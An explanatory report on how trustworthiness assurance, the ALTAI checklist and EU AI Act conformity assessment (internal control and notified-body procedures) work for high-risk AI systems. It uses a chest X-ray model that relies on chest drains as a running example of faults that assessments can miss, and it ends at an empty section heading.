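# Trustworthiness assurance and conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems: how the methods work and what they miss

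## What does it mean to assure that a high-risk AI system is trustworthy?

Trustworthiness assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that an AI system has the properties people need it to have, such as being safe or treating job applicants fairly. Engineers have done similar work on aircraft, railways and medical devices for decades. In the European Union, it is becoming a legal duty for AI as well. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulation published in 2024 and amended in 2026, providers (the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must show before sale that their high-risk systems meet its requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, these rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

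### What makes a system high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. A provider can argue that a system on this list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document that judgement. A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk.

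Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of disease takes the product route because it is a medical device and EU device law normally requires an outside examination of such software. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), lane assistance in a car can count as a safety component even if the manufacturer intends it only to improve the driving experience, because a malfunction that steers the car into a collision would endanger people. (Vehicles fall under a section of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and they are regulated mainly under vehicle law.) The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. Such software is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can unfairly shut people out of work, and the Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as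 to health and safety.

### What trustworthy means

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It follows an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which the relevant expectations depend on the system and its setting. Under this definition, a CV screener is not trustworthy if nobody can check that it is fair, even if it is.

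In Europe the usual list of expectations comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people whom the European Commission brought together in 2018. The group's ethics guidelines of 2019 contain seven requirements. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), the voluntary checklist that the same group completed in 2020, breaks them down as follows:

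1. Human agency and oversight, including fundamental rights.
2. Technical robustness and safety: resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.
3. Privacy and data governance: respect for privacy, the quality and integrity of data, and access to it.
4. Transparency: traceability, explainability and communication.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: freedom from unfair bias, and a design that everyone can use, including people with disabilities.
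6. Societal and environmental well-being: sustainability, social impact, and effects on society and democracy.
7. Accountability: auditability, the reduction and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs and redress.

These are ethical guidelines, and the binding requirements of the AI Act only partly match them. A Portuguese government page, *Certification and Conformity Assessment*, lists the legal requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and robustness. It has no separate entry for societal and environmental well-being. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024), written while the Act was still a draft, bases its assurance method on all seven ethical requirements and treats them as equally important. On that view, a provider that has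 measured only accuracy has dealt with part of one requirement.

### Four instruments and three kinds of assessor

The requirements state aims, and an organisation needs a procedure for showing that a particular system meets them. Four kinds of procedure are in use or being written into law.

| Instrument | Who performs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, such as ALTAI | The organisation that develops or uses the system | Its own answers to a list of questions | An overview of risks, and of measures in place or missing |
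| Structured assessment | Experts who follow a fixed procedure, often from outside | Documents, test results, interviews, sometimes the system itself | Findings and recommendations |
| Assurance case | Usually the provider's engineers; a reviewer may then challenge it | Claims about the system, with tests and analyses to support them | A written argument that the system has a stated property in a stated use |
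| Conformity assessment | The provider itself, or a notified body (an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task) | Technical documentation and evidence of how the provider manages quality | An EU declaration of conformity, plus a certificate where a notified body took part |

The instruments overlap in practice. A provider might use a checklist early in development, write an assurance case as the design settles, and then submit that case as part of the documentation for a conformity assessment. Of the four, only conformity assessment has a legal definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. A system can therefore conform and still fail to meet an expectation that no requirement covers.

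Assessments differ in who carries them out as well as in which instrument they use. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* introduces the international vocabulary for this field, which distinguishes first-, second- and third-party assessment. The first party is the organisation that supplies the system, the second is a customer or someone else with a user's interest in it, and the third is independent of both. For X-ray software, the manufacturer is the first party, a hospital that tries the software on its own patients' images before buying is the second, and a notified body is the third.

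The provider of a high-risk AI system will often carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspection. This procedure, known as internal control, generally applies to high-risk systems outside the products that EU law already regulates.

### A fault on which to test the methods

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Many of the collapsed lungs in a large collection of hospital images therefore appear with a drain, and a model trained on those images can score well partly by recognising the drain. Such a model does best on patients who have already been treated and worst on untreated patients, for whom an alarm would be useful.

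*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a model another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that collapsed lungs without drains were very common among the cases it missed. A radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, so the team could score the model on each group separately.

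Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Group of collapsed lungs | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
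| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All cases | 0.87 | – |

The overall figure of 0.87 closely matched the published result for this type of model and does not reveal the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which an average conceals poor results in some unlabelled subgroups of the data. A shortcut like the drain is one cause, and another is that the cases in a subgroup are rare and hard to see. In the same study, a hip-fracture model had a sensitivity (the share of real fractures it caught) of 0.981 across 643 fractures but 0.900 for the 38 subtle ones.

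These 2019 results come from a model that was already a reproduction of earlier work, so they illustrate a type of fault but don't show how well current products perform. The type has persisted, though. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), which compares large models pre-trained for medical use, reports the same split on small collapsed lungs.

Most of the models classified well when the image showed a chest tube. When the researchers left the pre-trained model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, no model did better than random guessing on images without a tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found weaker signs of the shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the model's confidence that they had one was higher if a chest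 tube was present.

Each product on the market has to be tested for the fault separately. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Annalise.ai, looked for hidden stratification in that company's commercial chest X-ray system, so the study is largely a first-party assessment. They call the drain problem the "classic example", but they tested how well the system judges the position of catheters and tubes instead. Across 2,568 X-ray studies, the AUC for position ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 depending on the type of device. They could not score the system on tracheostomy tubes because the test set contained only correctly placed ones.

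### Deficiency, detection and false reassurance

The drain shortcut is an example of a deficiency, which is a fault in a system, its data or its surrounding process that breaks a requirement or could cause harm. An assessment's detection rate is the share of existing deficiencies that it finds. For a single fault and a simple verdict, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
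|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | False reassurance | Fault detected |
| **Fault absent** | Justified pass | False alarm |

If an assessor required an overall AUC of at least 0.85, the drain model would pass and fall in the top left cell. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned of this outcome. They wrote that results on a held-out test set "may be falsely reassuring", and they could easily imagine a regulator approving a model on such figures.

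Real assessments are less clear-cut than the table. A system usually has several faults, and an assessor who finds three and sees them repaired but misses a fourth still gives false reassurance. A system can also fail the assessment for one reason while a serious, unrelated fault goes unnoticed. Checklists and expert reports often give no verdict, and the closest equivalent to a pass is then a report that does not mention the fault.

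The chance that a system is faulty despite passing an assessment depends on the assessment's detection rate and on how common faults were beforehand, and people rarely know either for AI systems. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 have a serious fault. An assessment catches 12 of the 20, a detection rate of 60%, and wrongly fails 8 of the 80 sound systems. Of the 80 systems that pass, 8 are faulty, or one in ten. If 50 of the 100 systems had been faulty, the same assessment would have passed 20 faulty systems and 45 sound ones, so almost a third of the passes would have been wrong.

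### Why detection rates are seldom known, and how to estimate them

An assessor can count the faults found, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number missed, and assessors normally stop looking once a system passes. The data needed to find the missed faults may not exist yet. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for chest drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate classifier to supply them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the more general point that the groups on which imaging systems fail do not always match the information developers have. An assessor could therefore compare results correctly by age and sex and still miss a failure related to chest drains.

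One remedy is to plant known faults and count how many the assessors find, since the total is then certain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes a realistic way to create such a fault, using training data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs came with a drain. The data were meant for testing a repair, but the same method would produce a faulty model to give to an assessor. A fault that researchers already know about can serve the same purpose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an automatic method that sorts a model's cases into clusters and compares their error rates. It worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. On a set of limb X-rays, it barely separated the groups they knew to differ. Planted faults also have a weakness, because the people who choose them may pick ones that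 are easier to find than those that arise by accident.

Another way to estimate how many faults an assessment missed is to have two assessors examine the same system independently and compare their lists. Suppose assessor A finds 10 faults, assessor B finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. A found 4 of B's 8 faults, so A's detection rate is about 50%. B found 4 of A's 10, so B's is about 40%. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 faults. The assessors found 14 of these between them, so about 6 remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the assessors miss faults independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both work from test data without drain labels, both will miss the drain shortcut, and the estimate will be too low. The same caution applies to inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent assessors reach the same result. Wide disagreement shows that at least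 one assessor is wrong, but assessors may also agree because they all overlooked the same fault.

The last method is to watch what goes wrong after approval, through incident reports, recalls and later studies. These faults occur in real use, and any that existed at the time of the assessment but went unreported by the assessor are definite misses. Counting them gives only a minimum, because many faults never come to light. The drain shortcut could stay hidden for a long time because a hospital would see good overall figures and each missed case would look like an ordinary error. Investigators also have to exclude faults that arose after somebody changed the software or began using it on different patients. To do that, they need a record of how the system performed when it passed.

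## What must a provider do before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the European Union, a provider must ensure that it meets seven legal requirements, run a quality management system, write a technical file and complete a conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, applies these duties from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

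### The requirements in Articles 9 to 15

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and judge whether the residual risk (what remains after all protective measures) is acceptable |
| 10. Data | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for gaps and harmful biases |
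| 11. Technical documentation | Write a file before sale that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13. Transparency | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout the system's life |

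These seven articles are separate from the seven requirements in the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the matching number is a coincidence. Recital 27 of the Act describes the guidelines' requirements as non-binding principles, and no authority can fine a provider under the Act merely for falling short of them.

The two lists also divide the subject differently. Documentation and record-keeping have their own articles in the Act, whereas the guidelines treat them as parts of transparency and accountability. Fairness has its own heading in the guidelines, but Articles 9 to 15 cover it mainly by requiring providers to look for bias in data. Environmental well-being appears outside those articles, in Article 95, as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct.

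The articles are broad, and guides for providers often turn them into questions. For Article 10, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), which predates the amendment, includes the question "Were high-quality datasets used for training, validation, and testing?" The maker of an X-ray model that has learned to recognise chest drains could sincerely answer yes, because its images may be sharp, genuine and correctly labelled for collapsed lungs. The problem is that some patients had already been treated with a drain when the X-ray was taken, and a general question about quality may not bring that to mind.

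### The quality management system and the technical file

A quality management system is the written policies and procedures a company uses to control its work. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, including design control, data management, risk management, incident reporting, and a framework that makes named staff and managers responsible. The company must also specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often.

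Annex IV lists what the technical documentation for each AI system must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its design, the origin and labelling of its data, and the risk management work. The provider must explain why its performance measures suit the system and attach test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

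An assessor who looks at only the procedures or only the file will miss one of two situations. A company can have an excellent procedure for testing subgroups but apply it to the wrong ones, or it can have poor procedures and still produce a sound product because one engineer was careful.

The 2026 amendment eased both duties for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the documentation on a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up. Notified bodies must accept this form. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way.

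### Internal control under Annex VI

The legal text on internal control, the provider's assessment of its own system, is very short. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* gives the provider three tasks:

1. Verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
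3. Verify that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

Internal control consists largely of the provider reviewing its own documentation, and none of these tasks involves running the system. The provider should already have tested the system, because Article 9 requires testing before sale against measures and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance.

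These checks can therefore miss an omission in the testing. If nobody scored the X-ray model on patients without drains, the file contains no such score. The file still matches the development process, so the third task will not reveal the gap. A company can ask colleagues who had no part in the development to review the file, but Annex VI does not require this.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

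The other procedure brings in a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, this body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and submits both sets of documents. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.
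2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and gives its reasons.
3. It examines the technical file. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
4. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only once other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.
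6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
7. After certification it audits the provider periodically, and it may run additional tests on the system during those audits.

Under either procedure, the provider must test the system. A notified body must test it only when it finds the provider's tests inadequate, so a system can receive a certificate even if nobody outside the company has ever run it. Annex VII still gives the notified body powers that have no equivalent in Annex VI, above all the power to see the data and demand a new test. Whether outside assessors find more faults is an empirical question.

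After passing the assessment, the provider must draw up an EU declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. It must also affix the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules, with the notified body's number if one took part. Systems listed in Annex III generally also go into an EU database. In exceptional cases, such as an urgent threat to public security or to people's lives, Article 46 lets an authority allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete.

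The CE marking does not protect the provider from liability for a defective product, according to Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They add that a completed procedure is often not enough to conclude that a product meets every mandatory safety requirement. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of organisations that assess products, so they have direct experience of the system and also a professional interest in outside assessment.

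### Which systems take which route

Article 43 assigns the procedures. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43* page, with the changes that the 2026 amendment made for products.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice |
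| Biometric systems without such standards | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Every other use in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Usually a notified body |
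| AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | The product's own law | Whoever that law designates |

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers must therefore use internal control. They will assess their own software for ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring people for credit before selling it, and they cannot opt for the Annex VII procedure instead. The Commission can extend all or part of that procedure to these areas, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity.

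Biometric systems are those that recognise emotions, sort people into categories by their physical traits, or identify them remotely, for instance by face. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use such a system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. Under the 2026 amendment, if a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model and that system needs outside assessment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is generally responsible for the assessment and must entrust the work to notified bodies.

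For products in Section A, the required assessment depends on laws that mostly predate the AI Act. EU product law uses eight common assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Jacobs and colleagues found that each applies to at least some of these products. Some modules include audits of the company, while others focus on the product. Medical devices have their own procedures.

This reliance on older laws leaves gaps. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices need none, even those in a class that would normally require one. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI in these devices therefore falls outside the high-risk category and does not have to meet any of the seven requirements.

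The classification is less clear for products whose manufacturers can avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these products can be high-risk, although a literal reading of Article 6 would exclude them too, since their law does not strictly require third-party assessment. Article 43 lets these manufacturers assess themselves only if they have also applied standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts where standards are lacking) covering all the AI requirements. This rule would be pointless if their products were never high-risk. The amended text also supports this view, since it now says that a high-risk classification does not by itself force such a manufacturer to use a notified body.

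### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

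The steps in Annexes VI and VII did not change, but they apply differently to products. Under the original Article 43(3), an assessor of a medical device or a lift had to apply Annex VII's checks on the technical file but not its examination of the quality management system. Nobody had to examine that system unless the product's own law required it.

Jacobs and colleagues considered this a serious weakness. They argued that an assessor can find out little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can fully trace. Much then depends on how the company reacts when the system behaves unexpectedly, and an assessor can judge that only by examining the company. Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the Commission's proposed remedy, which would have added the quality management check but deleted the checks on the file. In some sectors, an assessor could then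 have approved the company without looking at the AI system.

The final text of the AI Act keeps the provisions on data access, further tests and access to the model, and adds Annex VII's examination of the quality management system and periodic audits. Older guides describe a weaker procedure than the one now in force. The Commission's Article 43 page also displayed the superseded paragraph, under a notice that the law had changed.

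Other parts of the amendment narrow the Act's scope. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. The corresponding AI Act duties may then no longer apply, so a maker of X-ray software preparing for 2028 does not yet know exactly which duties will remain.

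A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without an AI Act assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. X-ray software first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years under medical device law alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

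### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical instructions. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

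European Parliament Research reported on 21 October 2026 that one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, had come out that month and that the rest were still in development. The unfinished ones include those on risk management, data, and accuracy. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's analysis of the October 2025 draft, explains that providers gain the presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The standard concerns Article 17 and tells a company how to organise its work. Even after it is cited, following it creates no presumption that an AI system meets Articles 9 to 15.

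Without standards that cover the seven requirements, a provider of a biometric system cannot choose internal control and must go to a notified body. Product manufacturers also lose the option of assessing themselves, unless the Commission adopts common specifications instead. If the standards arrive before the rules apply, outside assessment will become less common.

An organisation that wants to become a notified body must satisfy a national authority that it is competent and independent. The final step is an official communication to the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were behind in appointing these authorities, which could delay AI medical devices.

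It is hard to give a firm total of designated bodies for late 2026. The authoritative record is the public list that the Commission must keep up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page. A count from that list would understate how many organisations may do the work, because notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them too. An authority must first have checked certain points about their independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

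That deadline falls about six months before the product rules begin. According to the recital that explains it, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so manufacturers will probably need a fully designated body by the time assessment becomes compulsory. Designation also has a defined scope, so a body that wants to assess X-ray software needs one code for AI in medical devices and another for machine learning systems that process images. Experience with pacemakers or hip implants will not be enough for the second code.

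### The dispute over missing thresholds

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15), "sufficiently" representative data (Article 10) and "acceptable" residual risk (Article 9), but it sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

Such a requirement is arguably very hard to fail, because the provider chooses the measure of accuracy and the threshold and, under internal control, also decides whether the system meets it. One maker of X-ray software could require its system to detect 95% of collapsed lungs, another could accept 80%, and both could declare conformity. An authority challenging the second company would have to argue that 80% was inappropriate without any agreed figure to cite. Careful companies are also at a disadvantage, since they pay to meet a higher standard that buyers cannot easily recognise from the CE marking.

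Defenders of the wording can reply that thresholds belong in standards for each sector, because the right figure depends heavily on the use. More misses are acceptable in a tool that only moves urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue than in one that clears images no doctor will read. For a CV screener, it isn't even clear what accuracy means, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. A number in the Act would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, and legislators would struggle to update it. For this reason, EU product laws commonly set the aims and leave technical detail to standards. The Act does guard against convenient choices in one way, by requiring the provider to fix its measures and thresholds before testing.

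The reply is convincing as an account of how to write a law, but most of the sector thresholds have yet to be written. The one finished standard covers management. CEN and CENELEC are preparing the others at the Commission's request, and these have to serve every kind of high-risk AI, so they are more likely to explain how to choose a threshold than to set one for collapsed lungs. Measurement also remains difficult. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European technical report, lists data quality and metrics among the technical challenges. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with individual product laws. Those standards would be a sensible place for medical thresholds, but the amendment sets no date for completing them.

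A threshold would also have to apply to the right patients. Suppose a test set contains 200 collapsed lungs, 160 with a drain and 40 without, and the system detects 152 of the 160 (95%) but only 24 of the 40 (60%).

| Patients | Collapsed lungs | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 176 | 88% |

In this invented example, the system would meet a standard requiring 85% overall but fall far short of one requiring 85% for untreated patients. For faults of this kind, whether a standard specifies the groups to test matters more than whether it sets the threshold at 80% or 90%.

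### The chest X-ray system on its route

The chest X-ray system follows the product route. EU medical device law normally puts diagnostic software in class IIa or higher, where a notified body must assess the device. Suppose the maker first sells the system after 2 August 2028 and the system has the drain fault.

A team could first identify the fault during risk management. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described it in 2019, so a team that searches the medical AI literature should find it, and would have trouble arguing later that the risk was unforeseeable. If it instead lists risks from memory, it might include poor image quality, cyberattacks and overreliance by doctors but omit drains.

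The data work under Article 10 offers the best early opportunity to catch the problem with drains. Someone has to compare the patients with collapsed lungs in the data with those the system will be used on, and count how many already have a drain. The article covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, so it is not limited to age, sex and ethnicity. But if the images have no label for drains, a provider could check the labels it has, find nothing wrong and honestly believe it had met the requirement.

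The provider must then test the system and compile the technical file. How it words the intended purpose strongly affects whether a reader will notice that the test images show the wrong population. If it writes that the software is for patients arriving in an emergency department, a careful reader will notice the mismatch, because most of those patients will not yet have a drain. Writing "adult chest X-rays" instead would hide it. The duty to report accuracy for specific groups helps only if somebody thinks of untreated patients as a group.

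The notified body could then catch what the provider missed by inspecting the data and requiring the provider to score treated and untreated patients separately. This would take little work, since a radiologist would need to label only the collapsed lungs in the test set. A poor result would justify refusing the certificate, and if the training data were to blame, the provider would have to retrain the model before applying again. But no rule requires the assessor to ask about drains, and an assessor without experience in radiology may accept a good overall score.

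It is also unclear how closely the assessor would read this file. For many class IIa and IIb devices, medical device law lets a notified body examine the documentation for only a representative sample of a manufacturer's products. The amended Article 43 contains no rule on how this sampling fits with the checks on the AI system's own documentation. If sampling also applies to those checks and the notified body picks another product, it could still learn from examining the quality management system that the company has no procedure for finding subgroups, but it would probably not find the drain fault before the product is sold.

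## How does the ALTAI checklist work, and do different assessors get the same result?

ALTAI is the expert group's voluntary checklist. An organisation answers questions about its own AI system, and the web version turns the answers into a list of recommendations and a chart with one score for each of the seven ethical requirements. In a study published in 2026, three researchers and a company separately used ALTAI to assess the same system, and their scores differed widely.

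### From draft list to web tool

The High-Level Expert Group published a first version of the list in April 2019 as part of its ethics guidelines, and the European Commission piloted it from 26 June to 1 December. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Participants could complete an online questionnaire, which had separate versions for technical and non-technical people, or share good practice through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The introduction to the final list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, also mentions fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

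The feedback concerned the list's practicality, content and structure, and its relation to existing rules. On the tool's website, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence says it responded by shortening the list, letting users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, and separating legal obligations from recommendations. It also tried to remove adjectives that people could interpret differently and questions that overlapped. The group presented the final version on 17 July 2020.

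A team led by Barry O'Sullivan at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, an Irish research organisation, built the ALTAI web tool, according to a review by Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023).

Surveys and interviews are a good way to learn what people think of a questionnaire, but finding out whether it exposes faults, or whether two teams would answer it alike, requires a study in which several teams assess the same system.

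### How the tool turns answers into scores

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI, many with sub-questions. The section on robustness and safety is the longest, followed by the one on fairness. Before starting ALTAI, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks whether the system could, for instance, discriminate against people or harm children. ALTAI does not include this assessment, and Radclyffe and colleagues object that an organisation can skip it or do badly on it with no effect on its ALTAI scores.

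The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains the colours that distinguish the items in the web tool:

- White questions establish the features of the AI system.
- Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations.
- Red items let the organisation rate its own compliance with the requirement.

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale for these self-ratings, which runs from 0 ("non-existing") through 1 ("completely inadequate"), 2 ("almost adequate") and 3 ("adequate") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The finished chart is a radar chart, or spider diagram, with a score marked on each of its seven axes.

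The recommendations can be little more than the questions turned into instructions. For example, one question is whether the organisation has taken measures to protect the system's integrity, robustness and security against attacks over its lifecycle. The company in the 2026 study received a recommendation, in almost the same words, to put such measures in place. A recommendation like this repeats a gap the team has just admitted to, so it can't help the team find gaps it doesn't know about.

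Rajamäki and colleagues point out that the developers have not published how each answer contributes to the scores in the chart. Radclyffe and colleagues could not tell what the tool does with free-text answers.

The reported results also leave unclear how ALTAI's scores relate to its recommendations. Rajamäki and colleagues write that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations, though most readers would expect the reverse. In their study of three health projects, fairness received 43 recommendations, but robustness, which they describe as the worst result, received only five. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports lower scores for human agency and societal well-being, but the tool made no recommendations on either, which leaves a team without guidance on what to fix.

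The High-Level Expert Group on AI advises organisations to complete the checklist as a team. It suggests including designers, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. If nobody on the team can answer a question, the group recommends seeking outside help.

The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and it accepts no liability for losses from relying on the results. Only the user can see the results, which are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement".

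### The drain fault and a sincere yes

Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray system fills in ALTAI honestly, without having noticed that its model relies on chest drains.

| Question, with ALTAI's wording in quotation marks | Honest answer | What the answer leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Do measures ensure that the data are "up-to-date, of high quality, complete and representative of the environment" of use? | Yes. The images are recent and come from several hospitals. | Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. |
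| Is there "a series of steps to monitor, and document the AI system's accuracy"? | Yes. The team scores each new version on a test set and files the result. | The score combines treated and untreated patients. |
| "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" | Yes. The team compared men with women and older patients with younger ones. | Nobody compared patients with and without a drain. |

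A footnote to the second question sensibly warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests counting false positives and false negatives as well. This would not be enough here, because a total count of false negatives does not show that 16 of the system's 24 misses in the previous section's invented test set were among patients without a drain.

The third question comes closest to covering the fault. A radiologist who reads "problematic use cases" might well think of patients who have not been treated yet, but an engineer or a lawyer probably would not. The advice to include front-line staff is therefore very important, but the tool will produce a chart even if a company ignores that advice.

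A company can answer all three questions by pointing to a measure it has in place, but the drain fault appears only in the results of a particular measurement. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* similarly argues that yes or no answers to the list are not enough, and that the designer should justify choosing one safeguard over another. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes the related criticism that ALTAI came without a criterion for judging the answers. If the third question also required the name of each group and the system's score on it, the company would have to write down "men, women, over 60, under 60", and a reader with medical knowledge could then see what was missing.

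### Four assessments of one recommender

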